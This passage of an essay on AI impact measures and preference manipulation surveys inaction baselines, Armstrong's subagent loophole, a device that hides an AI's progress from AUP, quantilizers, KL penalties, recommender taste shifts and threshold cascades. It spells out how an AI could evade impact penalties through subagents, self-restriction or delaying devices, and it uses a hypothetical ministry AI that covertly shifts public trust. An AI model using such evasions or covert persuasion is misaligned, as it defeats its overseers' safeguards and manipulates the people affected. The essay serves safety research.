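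Suppose V is 1 while a vase is whole and 0 once it breaks. An agent puts the vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. With γ = 0.9, the rollout value is 0.19 after the agent's action and would have been 1 if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty is 0.81.

The discount strongly affects how much slow social effects count. If each step lasts a week and γ is 0.99, an effect that appears after ten years counts for about half a per cent of its size. Turner and colleagues used a simpler method in their gridworlds, comparing the rollouts at a single future step. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, that method misses anything that happens later.

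If the rollouts run to a fixed date without any discount, limiting the steps really does limit the total. Let F_n be some feature of the country on that date, such as the share of people who trust their doctors, if the AI acts for n steps and then stops. The penalty for step n is the difference between F_n and F_(n−1). Over 100 steps, the penalties satisfy

|F_1 − F_0| + |F_2 − F_1| + … + |F_100 − F_99| ≥ |F_100 − F_0|

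The right-hand side is the difference between the country after the AI's work and the country without it. Limiting the sum on the left therefore also limits the AI's total effect, however finely it divides its work. The result applies only to features the measure includes, and it assumes the AI predicts them correctly.

The sum on the left can be much larger than the total effect. A self-driving car on a winding road would crash at almost any bend if it did nothing, so steering changes what would happen next and incurs a penalty at every bend, even if the journey leaves the world almost unchanged. Krakovna and colleagues found that the penalty can also be too small. If the car would crash without the system, the system incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

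### A second system that does the work

A stepwise penalty depends on what the AI did at its latest step, so the AI may be able to avoid it by having something else act. Armstrong examined this possibility in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, with a proof in which an AI builds a subagent and then takes the null action forever.

The penalty measures the distance between the actual state of the world and the state that would have followed if the AI had taken the null action. Since the AI did take the null action, the two states are the same, and the penalty is zero under any distance measure, even one that compares billions of variables. The subagent can therefore pursue the AI's goal without restriction, as long as it never prevents the AI from taking the null action. The proof assumes a world without chance events. In a random world, two simulations of the same action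 can differ by chance, so some penalty remains, but it is unrelated to the subagent.

The ministry's AI could spend its first week writing a program that carries out the trust plan. It would then do nothing for fifteen years while the program adjusted search results and referrals, and the AI's measured effect would be zero in each weekly comparison.

Krakovna replied that the plain stepwise baseline misses all delayed effects, with or without a subagent, and that designers should judge it together with inaction rollouts. A rollout from the moment the AI finished its program would include the program's later work. She also suggested giving the AI an auxiliary goal that any active subagent would affect, such as reaching any state except the one before the subagent existed. The designer would only have to recognise that starting state, without defining subagents in general.

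Armstrong answered that the penalty for building a subagent must be larger than the penalty for doing the work safely. Designers want a useful AI, so they will set the penalty's weight low enough to permit some useful acts, and building a subagent might incur a smaller penalty than any of them. Krakovna agreed that the penalties need comparing. She added that an AI may gain by building a subagent because it then escapes the repeated penalties of the winding road.

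### What the subagent is still forbidden to do

Armstrong illustrated the dispute with small gridworlds in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot earns its reward when any robot steps on a blue button. A red button stands for a dangerous ability, and the robot incurs a penalty if it becomes able to get the red button pressed sooner than it could under the baseline. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so a robot avoiding the penalty has to take a long detour.

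If the robot has the parts, it can build a second robot and send that one down the short route. The first robot stays where it is, no closer to the red button, so its own ability to press the button doesn't change. This avoids the penalty only if the first robot gives up some control, by building a second robot that would ignore an order to press the red button. If the second robot would obey, the first could get the button pressed as soon as the second came near, and the penalty would rise.

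With the plain stepwise baseline, the second robot in Armstrong's example only has to wait two turns, so that the first robot could still reach the red button as quickly as before, and can then do anything it likes. Inaction rollouts are harder to get around because they simulate the first robot staying idle, which it also does in reality. The second robot therefore can't behave well in the simulation and badly in reality. It can get as close to the red button as it likes, but pressing the button raises the penalty.

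The penalty was meant to limit what the AI is able to do, but it now limits only what the subagent actually does. In the ministry's case, suppose one auxiliary goal is to win a referendum. AUP would penalise the AI for becoming able to sway the vote. A subagent could gain that influence without penalty, as long as it didn't affect the result or take orders about it. The country would then have a powerful system that was harmless only with respect to the auxiliary goals somebody had thought to include.

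Armstrong's results depend on what the measure counts as well as on the baseline.

| What the measure penalises | Can a subagent defeat it with the plain stepwise baseline? | With the initial inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in a long list of variables | Yes | No |
| Losses in the AI's own abilities | Yes | No |
| Gains in the AI's own abilities | Yes | Mostly |

The last row is the most worrying for AUP because supporters value it mainly for discouraging AIs from gaining power. Armstrong thinks subagents undermine relative reachability much less, since that measure is meant to stop an AI from losing options.

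An AI may not need a second system. AUP bases its penalty on what an AI could do next, so the AI can lower the penalty by restricting its own future actions. In Armstrong's example, a robot that disables its ability to turn can walk straight past the red button, because it can no longer turn to reach it. The ministry's AI might similarly make itself unable to write about elections and then acquire influence over every newspaper.

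One reader of Armstrong's examples traced the loophole to a formula that treats subagents and people alike. Extending the penalty to what other agents could achieve would give the AI a reason to hold people back, the same problem Turner had met with physical effects. A rule that covered subagents but exempted people would have to define a subagent, which Armstrong suspects is impossible in general. He asks how a designer would distinguish a robot programmed to roll past the button from a boulder that happens to do so.

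Armstrong devised these tricks himself, in worlds with one or two buttons. An AI with thirty auxiliary goals would have to satisfy many constraints at once, and nobody has shown that a trained agent would find a way to do so. But the AI only needs a subagent that gives it a smaller penalty than doing the job directly, not a penalty of zero, and a more capable AI would have more designs to choose from.

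### A device that hides progress

A reader of Turner's original proposal found a way to hide a long plan from AUP without using a subagent. Suppose an AI can seize control in 100 steps, and seizing control would be the best way to start pursuing every auxiliary goal. Each step brings the AI one step closer to control than doing nothing would, so it changes the AI's abilities and incurs a penalty.

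The AI first builds a device that watches it for the next 100 steps. If the AI never pauses during those steps, the device delays it by one step at the end. Otherwise, the device does nothing.

| | Steps of work | Pause | Delay from the device | AI gains control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI never pauses | 100 | 0 | 1 | 101 steps |
| The AI pauses once | 100 | 1 | 0 | 101 steps |

At every step, AUP compares working now with pausing now. Both lead to control after 101 steps, so the penalty is zero each time. The AI incurs a penalty only for building the device, and it loses one step.

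Adding up the penalties can't prevent this, because they are almost zero. The inequality for rollouts still holds, but in AUP, F is the AI's ability to achieve a goal. The device has made that ability look the same whether or not the AI makes progress.

### Turner's safeguards

Turner's original version of AUP counted past impacts because he had noticed that an AI could otherwise keep starting afresh. Suppose an AI's task is worth 1 point, and a leaflet campaign has an even chance of completing it but incurs a penalty of 0.1. If the campaign fails and the AI considers only future penalties, it has as much reason to run a second campaign as it had to run the first. If the campaigns keep failing, it might run fifty and cause 5 points of impact for a task worth 1.

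Under Turner's rule, any plan that includes an action also carries the penalties from all earlier actions, while doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. After ten failed campaigns, the past penalties add up to 1. An eleventh campaign would score below zero even if it succeeded, so the AI stops after ten at the latest. The rule also works against an AI that splits a large impact into small pieces, provided that the measure registers the pieces.

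The account resets to zero after a fixed period, which Turner called an epoch and suggested might last 100 years. If epochs lasted five years, an AI could use its full budget ten times in fifty years. Turner also worried that an AI might time its impact to occur just after an epoch ended. The formula that he and his colleagues later tested penalizes each step without carrying earlier penalties forward, so their experiments provide little evidence of how well the account works.

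Turner's second safeguard was an impact budget that designers start tiny and raise slowly. A tiny budget might prevent the AI from building Armstrong's capable subagent or the reader's delaying device. But once the budget is large enough to allow them, they can make a catastrophe use little of the budget, and the safety margin between reasonable plans and catastrophes disappears. Nobody knows which new plans the next increase will allow until they try it. One colleague warned Turner that greedy people would keep raising the budget. He agreed, but saw no way to choose a safe level automatically without relying on human values.

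Turner's third safeguard, which he called intent verification, was aimed at tricks such as the delaying device. For each action, the AI calculates how well it could achieve its main goal by the end of the epoch if it took that action now and worked towards the goal afterwards. It then makes the same calculation for doing nothing now. If the action doesn't score higher than doing nothing, the AI incurs a penalty of 1.01, which is more than any task is worth. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips could therefore make one without this penalty, but would incur it for building a device whose only use is to delay the AI.

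Turner noticed that the test would also block the 100 steps that follow the device, since none of them would bring control any closer than a pause would. He then saw that if the device imposes its delay with only 99 per cent probability, each step helps slightly and so passes the test. The whole plan then incurs about the same penalty as two ordinary steps, instead of the penalty for 100 steps it would incur without the device. However, the test would still block the AI from building the device.

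Turner also replied that AUP runs a long-term comparison, in which the AI takes the step and then idles until the end of the epoch. The device never imposes its delay in that comparison, so the AI's progress shows up. The reader then proposed a second device that would detect a long idle period and undo everything the AI had done. Because the AI would never actually idle, this cleanup would happen only in the simulation. Turner objected that cleaning up uses energy and is itself an impact. The reader thought the device could compensate by saving energy that people would otherwise have wasted, and they didn't settle the matter.

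The reader mainly objected that intent verification might block nearly all useful work. Suppose a paperclip takes five actions to make, and the best way to make many paperclips is to seize control first. After the first action, an AI that cared only about paperclips would abandon the unfinished paperclip and start seizing control. The test would therefore forbid that first action, because it would have achieved nothing, but would allow a first move towards seizing control.

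Turner thought designers could loosen a test that was too strict. The reader replied with an absurd filter that permits an action only if a random number exceeds some threshold. The strictest setting blocks every disaster, and designers can loosen the filter as much as they like, but no setting makes it useful. Turner took the comparison as a caricature, but the reader explained that he had meant only to show a gap in the argument. The gap remains, because nobody has shown that the test can allow ordinary work and still block the tricks.

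Intent verification would do little against the trust plan, because each adjustment to a search result or referral list makes high uptake slightly more likely and so serves the goal.

Of the three safeguards, only the account of past impacts clearly works, and it only adds up the impacts the measure has detected. Turner had also expected an AI to be penalized about as much for creating a powerful successor as for becoming that powerful itself, but Armstrong's robots are a counterexample.

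### Small departures from normal behaviour

Designers can also limit how far an AI departs from the way trusted people act, without measuring its effects on the world. Jessica Taylor proposed such a system in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with actions that trusted people might take, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by how well they serve the goal, keeps the best fraction q and picks one at random. Krakovna and colleagues note that this helps prevent side effects but gives no way to measure them.

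The method limits how much expected harm can grow, however people define harm, so it needs no list of human values. If q is 1 per cent, each remaining action becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. No outcome can therefore become more than 100 times as likely, and expected harm can grow by at most the same factor, 1/q. If the trusted people would cause a disaster once in a million times, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000.

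The guarantee covers a single choice, and it weakens quickly if the AI makes many. Suppose the ministry's officials would be equally likely to send any of eleven drafts of a letter. The AI discards the least persuasive draft and sends one of the other ten at random. Each of those ten becomes 1.1 times likelier, which seems a very small departure. But over 100 letters the factor for a whole series can reach

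1.1^100 ≈ 13,800

The officials, choosing at random, would avoid the least persuasive draft 100 times in a row in about one of every 13,800 campaigns, while the AI would do so in every campaign. If the officials had a one-in-a-million chance of writing a series that turned villages against their healers, the AI's chance could therefore be as high as 1.4 per cent.

That figure is a maximum. If a harm depends on a single bad letter, each letter sent is at most 1.1 times as likely to cause it. The factors multiply only when many letters have to push in the same direction, which is how gradual cultural change usually happens.

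Taylor's guarantee would hold if the AI chose only once, among whole campaigns. It could generate many series of 100 letters that the officials might write, discard the worst eleventh and pick one of the rest at random. No series would become more than 1.1 times likelier, but the campaign would be only slightly better than the officials' own. If the AI chose each letter separately, it would have to keep the factor for each one below about 1.001 to get the same guarantee. A designer who wants more help has to accept a larger factor for the whole campaign, and should be confident that the risks of the officials' usual letters would be acceptable even when multiplied by that factor.

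Developers of language models have used a softer restraint. They reward a model for good answers and subtract a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of an earlier version, the base policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the behaviour that scores best under this rule:

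π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y under the base policy, R(y) is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty. The model multiplies each of the base policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A reward advantage of 0.095β multiplies the odds of one answer over another by 1.1. If y is a series of 100 letters and each letter earns that advantage, the odds of the whole series over one that earns none increase by a factor of about 13,800.

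KL penalties add up over a series, so a departure split into small steps still counts in full, and a designer can limit the total. But the limit may allow more than it seems to. Making an event of probability p certain requires a divergence of at least ln(1/p). If the ministry allowed 0.1 per letter, the AI could diverge by 10 over 100 letters, enough to guarantee something that the base policy would do once in 22,000 campaigns.

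The base policy may also be a poor guide to what trusted people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied a base policy that uses Bayesian inference to predict a trusted person's behaviour, weighing many possible explanations of what the person has done so far. They proved that keeping an advanced AI close to such a prediction doesn't reliably control it.

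The problem comes from the predictor's uncertainty. Suppose the officials would never send letters that frighten parents, but the predictor has too little data to rule this out and assigns the first such letter a probability of 1 in 1,000. If an AI makes that letter certain, its divergence from the prediction grows by ln(1,000), or about 6.9 units. If the predictor then treats the letter as evidence that the officials have adopted a new style, it will assign a high probability to more frightening letters, and the next 99 will add very little divergence. The AI can therefore send 100 letters that the officials would never send and still stay fairly close to the prediction.

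Cohen and colleagues said that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show this failure exactly as their theory describes it, but they trained a language model with a KL penalty and found evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice. They propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An AI that followed the second rule would avoid frightening letters as long as it doubted the officials would send them. It would probably also refuse many harmless actions in situations the officials had never faced.

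Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, questioned whether designers should compare actions at all. A driver can end up in a ditch after one wrong turn of the wheel, even if every other action matches a careful driver's. They recommended comparing how often the AI and the trusted policy bring about each state of the world, and this worked better than the usual KL penalty in their simulations. For the ministry, this would mean comparing the country that the AI's letters produce with the country that the officials' letters would have produced. Someone would have to predict the second country and decide which features to compare.

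## Whether influence on people's preferences can be kept small

Two countries are hard to compare when their people want different things. Suppose the ministry's AI follows the trust plan for fifteen years and a pollster then asks citizens what they think of the plan. Most might approve, because they now believe the doctors and newspapers that praise it. In the country without the AI, most people would probably reject the same plan.

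A preference shift is a change in what people want, caused by a system's actions. Unlike a broken vase, it also changes the standard by which people judge the system. Nobody can reduce such shifts to zero. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects decades of evidence that people form their preferences partly by acting, using tools and dealing with others. Even the wording of a question can affect what people prefer. They view a medical treatment more favorably if they hear how many patients survive it than if they hear how many die, although the odds are identical. Schools and anti-smoking campaigns change preferences on purpose, and most people are glad that they do.

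### Whether people would notice

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that people may not notice when AI changes their culture. People can tell when they lose their jobs or their votes stop counting. But culture shapes what people find worth protecting, so those whose culture has drifted may feel no loss and therefore not resist. Sahoo calls this the reflexivity problem and considers culture the most dangerous part of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over society through many small handovers to AI systems. If the argument is right, elections, boycotts and public consultations offer little protection, because they depend on people objecting.

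*Memetic Capture* is a position paper and doesn't test this claim. The argument works only if the change reaches all the preferences people might use to judge it, in nearly everybody, before anyone objects. That is a strong assumption, because cultures don't always change like that. Censuses found that about half the people of Wales could speak Welsh in 1901 and only about a quarter in 1961. In 1962 the writer Saunders Lewis warned in a radio lecture that the language would die out, and campaigners founded the Welsh Language Society the same year. The share of speakers had already halved by then, but people could still see the loss because many still spoke Welsh and censuses had recorded the decline.

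People can also notice a change in themselves if only some of their preferences have changed. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Someone who watches videos until two every morning may want the next video and still think this is a poor way to live. The reflexivity argument is therefore strongest when the change is slow, reaches people's values as well as their habits, and leaves few people or records to show what people preferred before.

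Sahoo's own example of memetic capture is weak. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile, manipulative persona known as Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it, the press covered them, and researchers later found that they could easily prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. This suggests that AI systems can pass on a cultural pattern through their training data. But Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process that people can no longer recognise, and journalists were writing about Sydney within weeks.

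Sahoo wants assemblies of citizens to set binding limits on each type of cultural AI before anyone deploys it. The first assembly could judge by the standards people had before deployment. But the assemblies would meet every 18 months, and members of later ones might have grown up with AI tutors and companions that shaped their standards. Sahoo also proposes an index of how much of a culture people still produce, select and discuss among themselves. Old figures would stay on record, as the Welsh census figures did, but the assemblies would help decide how much each part of the index counts.

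### How a recommender comes to change tastes

An optimiser can shift people's preferences even if nobody tells it to. In an invented example, a video app's recommender earns a point for every click. At first, a user clicks on 5 out of 10 gardening videos and 3 out of 10 videos about political scandals. After three sessions of only scandal videos, the user comes to like them more and clicks on 8 out of 10. With ten videos per session, the totals are as follows.

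| Sessions counted | Clicks from gardening | Clicks from scandals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 100 | 145 |

A recommender that maximised clicks in the current session would show this user gardening videos. One that maximised total clicks over 20 sessions would try various sequences of videos on many users during training. Sequences that began with scandals would tend to end with higher totals, so training would make the recommender choose them more often. This only requires data in which some early videos lead to more clicks later, so it can happen even if the recommender has no goal of changing tastes and no concept of taste.

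*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons why some tastes produce more clicks than others. An app may have more videos for one taste than another, and people with a strong preference may click more than people with a mild one. Predictable users can also click more, because the recommender makes fewer wrong guesses about what they like.

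### Estimating the shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues wanted designers to estimate, before releasing a recommender, how it would change its users. Nobody can observe real people's preferences directly, so they tested their method on simulated users. They represented each user's taste as an angle that started near 130 degrees. At every step the recommender offered a mix of items and the user tended to pick one that suited their taste. Their taste then moved towards one that was easier to satisfy with the items they had come to expect. Users chose more predictably when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could gain by moving them there.

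A neural network trained on 7,500 recorded ten-step sequences learnt to infer users' tastes from their choices. Its predictions were nearly as good as those of an exact calculation that used the simulation's true rules. Carroll and colleagues could then estimate how tastes would change under a recommender that nobody had yet released.

They also needed a standard for which shifts in users' tastes were acceptable. They proposed the "natural" shift, the way tastes would move if the recommender chose its items at random. They scored each recommender's choices against users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have had after natural shifts. A recommender with the penalty maximised the sum of all three scores, and one without it maximised only the first.

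| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes after natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but it moved users' tastes far from where they had started and concentrated them in a narrow range. Judged by users' original tastes, the content it showed them had no value. The penalty kept tastes much closer to the originals. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent, which a company that sells advertising might consider large.

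The higher sums are weak evidence that the penalty works, since the penalised recommenders were maximising that sum. The test of the estimates is more informative. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-term recommenders on the neural network's simulated users, the network's estimates still ranked the penalised one higher, so a designer relying on them would have picked the right recommender. But the estimated gap was about 8 points when the true gap was about 12, mainly because the network overestimated how well the harmful, unpenalised recommender did.

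Carroll and colleagues built the simulation to reward changing people's tastes, and they warn that this incentive may not exist in every real setting. They also expect real people to change in more complicated ways, for example because their beliefs about the world change. The experiment therefore shows that the incentive can arise and that a penalty can counter it, but it can't show how strongly any real app shifts its users' preferences.

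### Staying near what would have happened anyway

The natural shift works like the initial inaction baseline, applied to people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues use a random feed as a stand-in for having no recommender, although a random feed also influences the people who watch it. A natural shift also isn't always good. Without the AI, vaccine uptake in the ministry's country would have fallen, perhaps because people were growing more suspicious of them. An AI required to keep opinions on their natural course would have to let that suspicion grow, and could not send a persuasive letter.

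Designers could instead shorten the period over which the AI's score counts. In the invented example, showing the scandals gains the recommender nothing if it looks five or fewer sessions ahead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers a person who can change once and can't change back. It proves that an AI that looks far enough ahead will always cause the change if the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best without it. In the example, the averages are 8 clicks a session after the change and 5 without it.

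A recommender with a short horizon also has no reason to avoid clickbait, which wins a click today but makes users trust the app less later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. In the simulation that represented tastes as angles, the recommender that looked one step ahead still moved users away from their original tastes, though less than the long-term one did. Shortening the horizon therefore removes only some of the reasons to influence people.

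### Ignoring gains made through changed preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let an AI affect people's preferences but stop it from profiting by the effect. They call a part of the world delicate if designers can't easily say what they want for it and a system could easily do harm by acting on it deliberately. Political beliefs are one of their examples. If a is an action and Z is the delicate part, an ordinary AI maximises

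U(a, Z(a))

where Z(a) is how Z will develop if the AI takes action a. An AI with a path-specific objective maximises

U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action, such as whatever a trusted system would have done. The AI works out what its action would achieve if people's preferences developed as they would have under the default.

In the video example, this removes the incentive to create a taste for scandals. The recommender has to calculate as if the user would keep clicking on 3 scandal videos in every 10. Over 20 sessions, the expected total is 60 clicks from scandals and 100 from gardening, so the recommender shows gardening.

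Farquhar and colleagues give an example to illustrate the difference between using something and merely affecting it. A robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A robot with the path-specific objective can't count on the short path being clear, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, though, it takes the short path. Similarly, a path-specific recommender wouldn't try to create a taste for scandals, but once a user had that taste, it would recommend scandals, which might strengthen the taste.

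The method is safe only if the delicate part is unlikely to be harmed by actions that aren't aimed at it, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But they say this could fail if the content that best fits a person's present views happens to radicalise them.

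Their own simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article, was unstable because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. But some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, so it strengthens their interest in those topics whether or not it gains by doing so.

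In the ministry's case, the method would work very well against the trust plan. If designers marked public trust as delicate, the AI would have to calculate uptake as if the plan hadn't changed trust, so its calculated uptake would be the same with or without the plan. But the AI's messages also work by changing people's minds, so designers would have to leave opinions about the vaccine unmarked. If the letters then also turned villagers away from their healers, the objective wouldn't penalize this. Designers would also have to estimate how trust would have developed under the default, and Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't establish such effects over more than one step without further assumptions.

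### Which of a person's preferences should count

A more direct solution would be to decide whose judgement the AI should satisfy, the person as they were at the start or the person they become. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers in their 2024 paper, partly using two stories.

In the first example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would hate this now and score the first showing at −100. It would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he would score every later showing at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing him the theories scores higher by the third step, when the total reaches +100.

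The second story adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Its main character, also named Derek, wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life he had wanted.

| Preferences that score the AI | Where this fails |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
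| Those the person ends up with | The AI can ignore every earlier objection, so it has even more reason to change people |
| Those the person started with | The AI keeps people's early views in place, or pushes Derek into a life he dislikes |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people to improve on them, and may still push Derek |
| Those of each moment, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | Often the AI can only do nothing |
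| Those of the present moment, looking one step ahead | The AI may use clickbait, and is less capable |
| One set that the designers choose | Designers must know which set is right, and the AI may still push Derek |
| Every set the person could come to have | Often the AI can only do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues think a common way of training language models resembles the second row. People read a finished answer and then rate it, so a model can gain by flattering them or hiding whatever would lower the rating.

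The last row is their own proposal. It lets the AI influence people only if all their possible preferences agree that the result is no worse than inaction. If θ stands for a set of preferences and π for the AI's plan, the condition is

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

where EU is expected utility, the average score weighted by probability. This would allow a tutor to teach a child to read if neither the child nor the future adult would prefer illiteracy. It would probably stop the ministry's AI from doing anything. Some citizens could come to oppose all vaccination, and by those preferences any rise in uptake is a loss. A person's possible future selves would each have a veto.

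All eight answers either reward some unwelcome influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single correct answer exists, but they suggest that an AI might still learn to make acceptable compromises. People do this when they help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of which wishes count.

They also noticed that the numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether an influence is bad. Suppose the AI offers Bob a running course instead of conspiracy theories. His dread of the first session counts as −100, and his enjoyment of each later one counts as +100. The arithmetic is the same, but most people would now want the AI to persuade him.

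### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann proposes judging changes in people's values by how they come about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, she argues that values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should not cause the illegitimate changes or prevent the legitimate ones.

Ammann illustrates the distinction with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening to jazz until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches jazz videos because a recommender keeps offering them, and becomes obsessed within a few weeks. All three end up with the same harmless taste. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate because he directed it and, unlike Elsa, could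 have stopped at any time. Finley falls somewhere in between.

The trust plan does badly by this standard because people can't redirect a process they don't know about. The messages resemble Finley's videos. People can see the letters and stop reading them, but they can't see how the AI chose the arguments for each reader. These judgements don't depend on the size of the change. Converting to a new religion after years of study is a large change that may be legitimate, and a hidden nudge towards one brand of soap may be illegitimate even though its effect is tiny.

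One reader doubted that self-direction was enough. An antidepressant can change what someone values, and a depressed person may be unable to direct the process, yet few people would call the treatment illegitimate. The reader also imagined people being paid a million dollars to take a pill that makes them slightly more like a murderer. Each pill makes the next more attractive, so a person could freely choose every step towards becoming someone they would once have feared. Ammann presents the account as a starting point and accepts that it would forbid some good outcomes, such as pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful.

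Kanwal and Tran similarly want designers to govern the whole course of people's preferences, keeping them coherent and grounded in good evidence. They also want people to endorse the changes on reflection, be protected from manipulation and keep the power to act when the future is uncertain. These conditions would rule out the trust plan, but they are hard to check, because the change itself may be why a person sincerely endorses it. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that asking people what they prefer helps form those preferences, so a ministry that surveyed its citizens every month would be influencing them too.

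### Evidence from conversations with AI

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that people were losing touch with reality or their own values through talking to an AI. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude models rated each conversation for the risk that the user would adopt false beliefs or leave moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the main model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Two of the paper's four authors were at Anthropic, which makes the models that did the rating, when they wrote it. The team has published its prompts so that others can repeat the work.

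Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared at a severe level in 0.076 per cent of conversations. For a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 76,000 such conversations a day. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. In 0.048 per cent of all conversations, users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted in ways that seemed to go against their own values.

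These last two groups matter to the reflexivity argument because they differed in whether users noticed. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and many regretted it at once. Some of them said, "It wasn't me." But most of those who had adopted a conspiracy theory or a similar belief went on believing it, even after they had lost money or friends over it. People probably recognise a message that doesn't sound like them more easily than a false belief, because the belief also changes how they interpret later events.

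Users' ratings followed the same pattern. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. Conversations in which people had acted against their values received a smaller share. An AI trained only to win approval could therefore learn to encourage false beliefs, much as a recommender rewarded for clicks could learn to create a taste for scandals.

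Companies don't train their models on raw ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which answers the preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring answers didn't make such takeovers much more or less common. Training on these scores therefore wouldn't reliably make a model less likely to take over people's judgement, though it might not make this more likely either.

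Between late 2024 and late 2025, the risks became more common in conversations that users rated. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Claude may have changed, users may have grown more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

None of this shows a lasting change in what people want. Sharma and colleagues didn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, and they had no comparison group of similar people who had talked to a friend or to nobody. In the main sample they found no confirmed case of someone adopting a moral judgement that wasn't really their own. But they could confirm a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed completely wouldn't see a problem to report.

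To detect a lasting shift, researchers would have to record people's values beforehand, randomly choose who talks to the AI, and question everyone again months or years later. The ministry could do this by starting its letters in a few districts. But it plans to send the letters for ten years, and a two-year trial could miss changes that take longer to appear.

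## Whether small pushes have small effects on a society

A trial of the ministry's letters could measure their effect on the people who read them. But people also watch one another. If one family stops going to the village festival, the neighbours may find it easier to stay at home, and the neighbours' absence may sway people who never received a letter.

### One person in a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join a behaviour before that person will. In his example, 100 people gather in a square where a riot might start, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without encouragement. That brings in the person with threshold 1, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 people riot.

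If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

A festival could end through the same arithmetic. In a village of 100 people, one man has stopped attending, and nobody follows him because the next most willing villagers would each stop only after two others had. The ministry's AI sends one of them a letter about clinics, which happens to weaken her attachment to the healers and lowers her threshold from 2 to 1. She stays at home, then so does the next villager, and so on until nobody attends. A cap on step size would allow the letter, and a penalty that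 added up the AI's steps would count only one. A limit on pace wouldn't help either, because the AI doesn't need to act again.

Granovetter's general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The spread stops when F(r) = r.

He also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent. The final number of rioters rises slowly to about 6 in 100 as the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds are spread, increases to about 12.2 points. Just beyond that, the number of rioters jumps to nearly 100. The same rule, applied to people giving up the festival with one round a month, gives these results for two similar villages.

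| Month | Share who have given up, spread of 12 | Share who have given up, spread of 13 |
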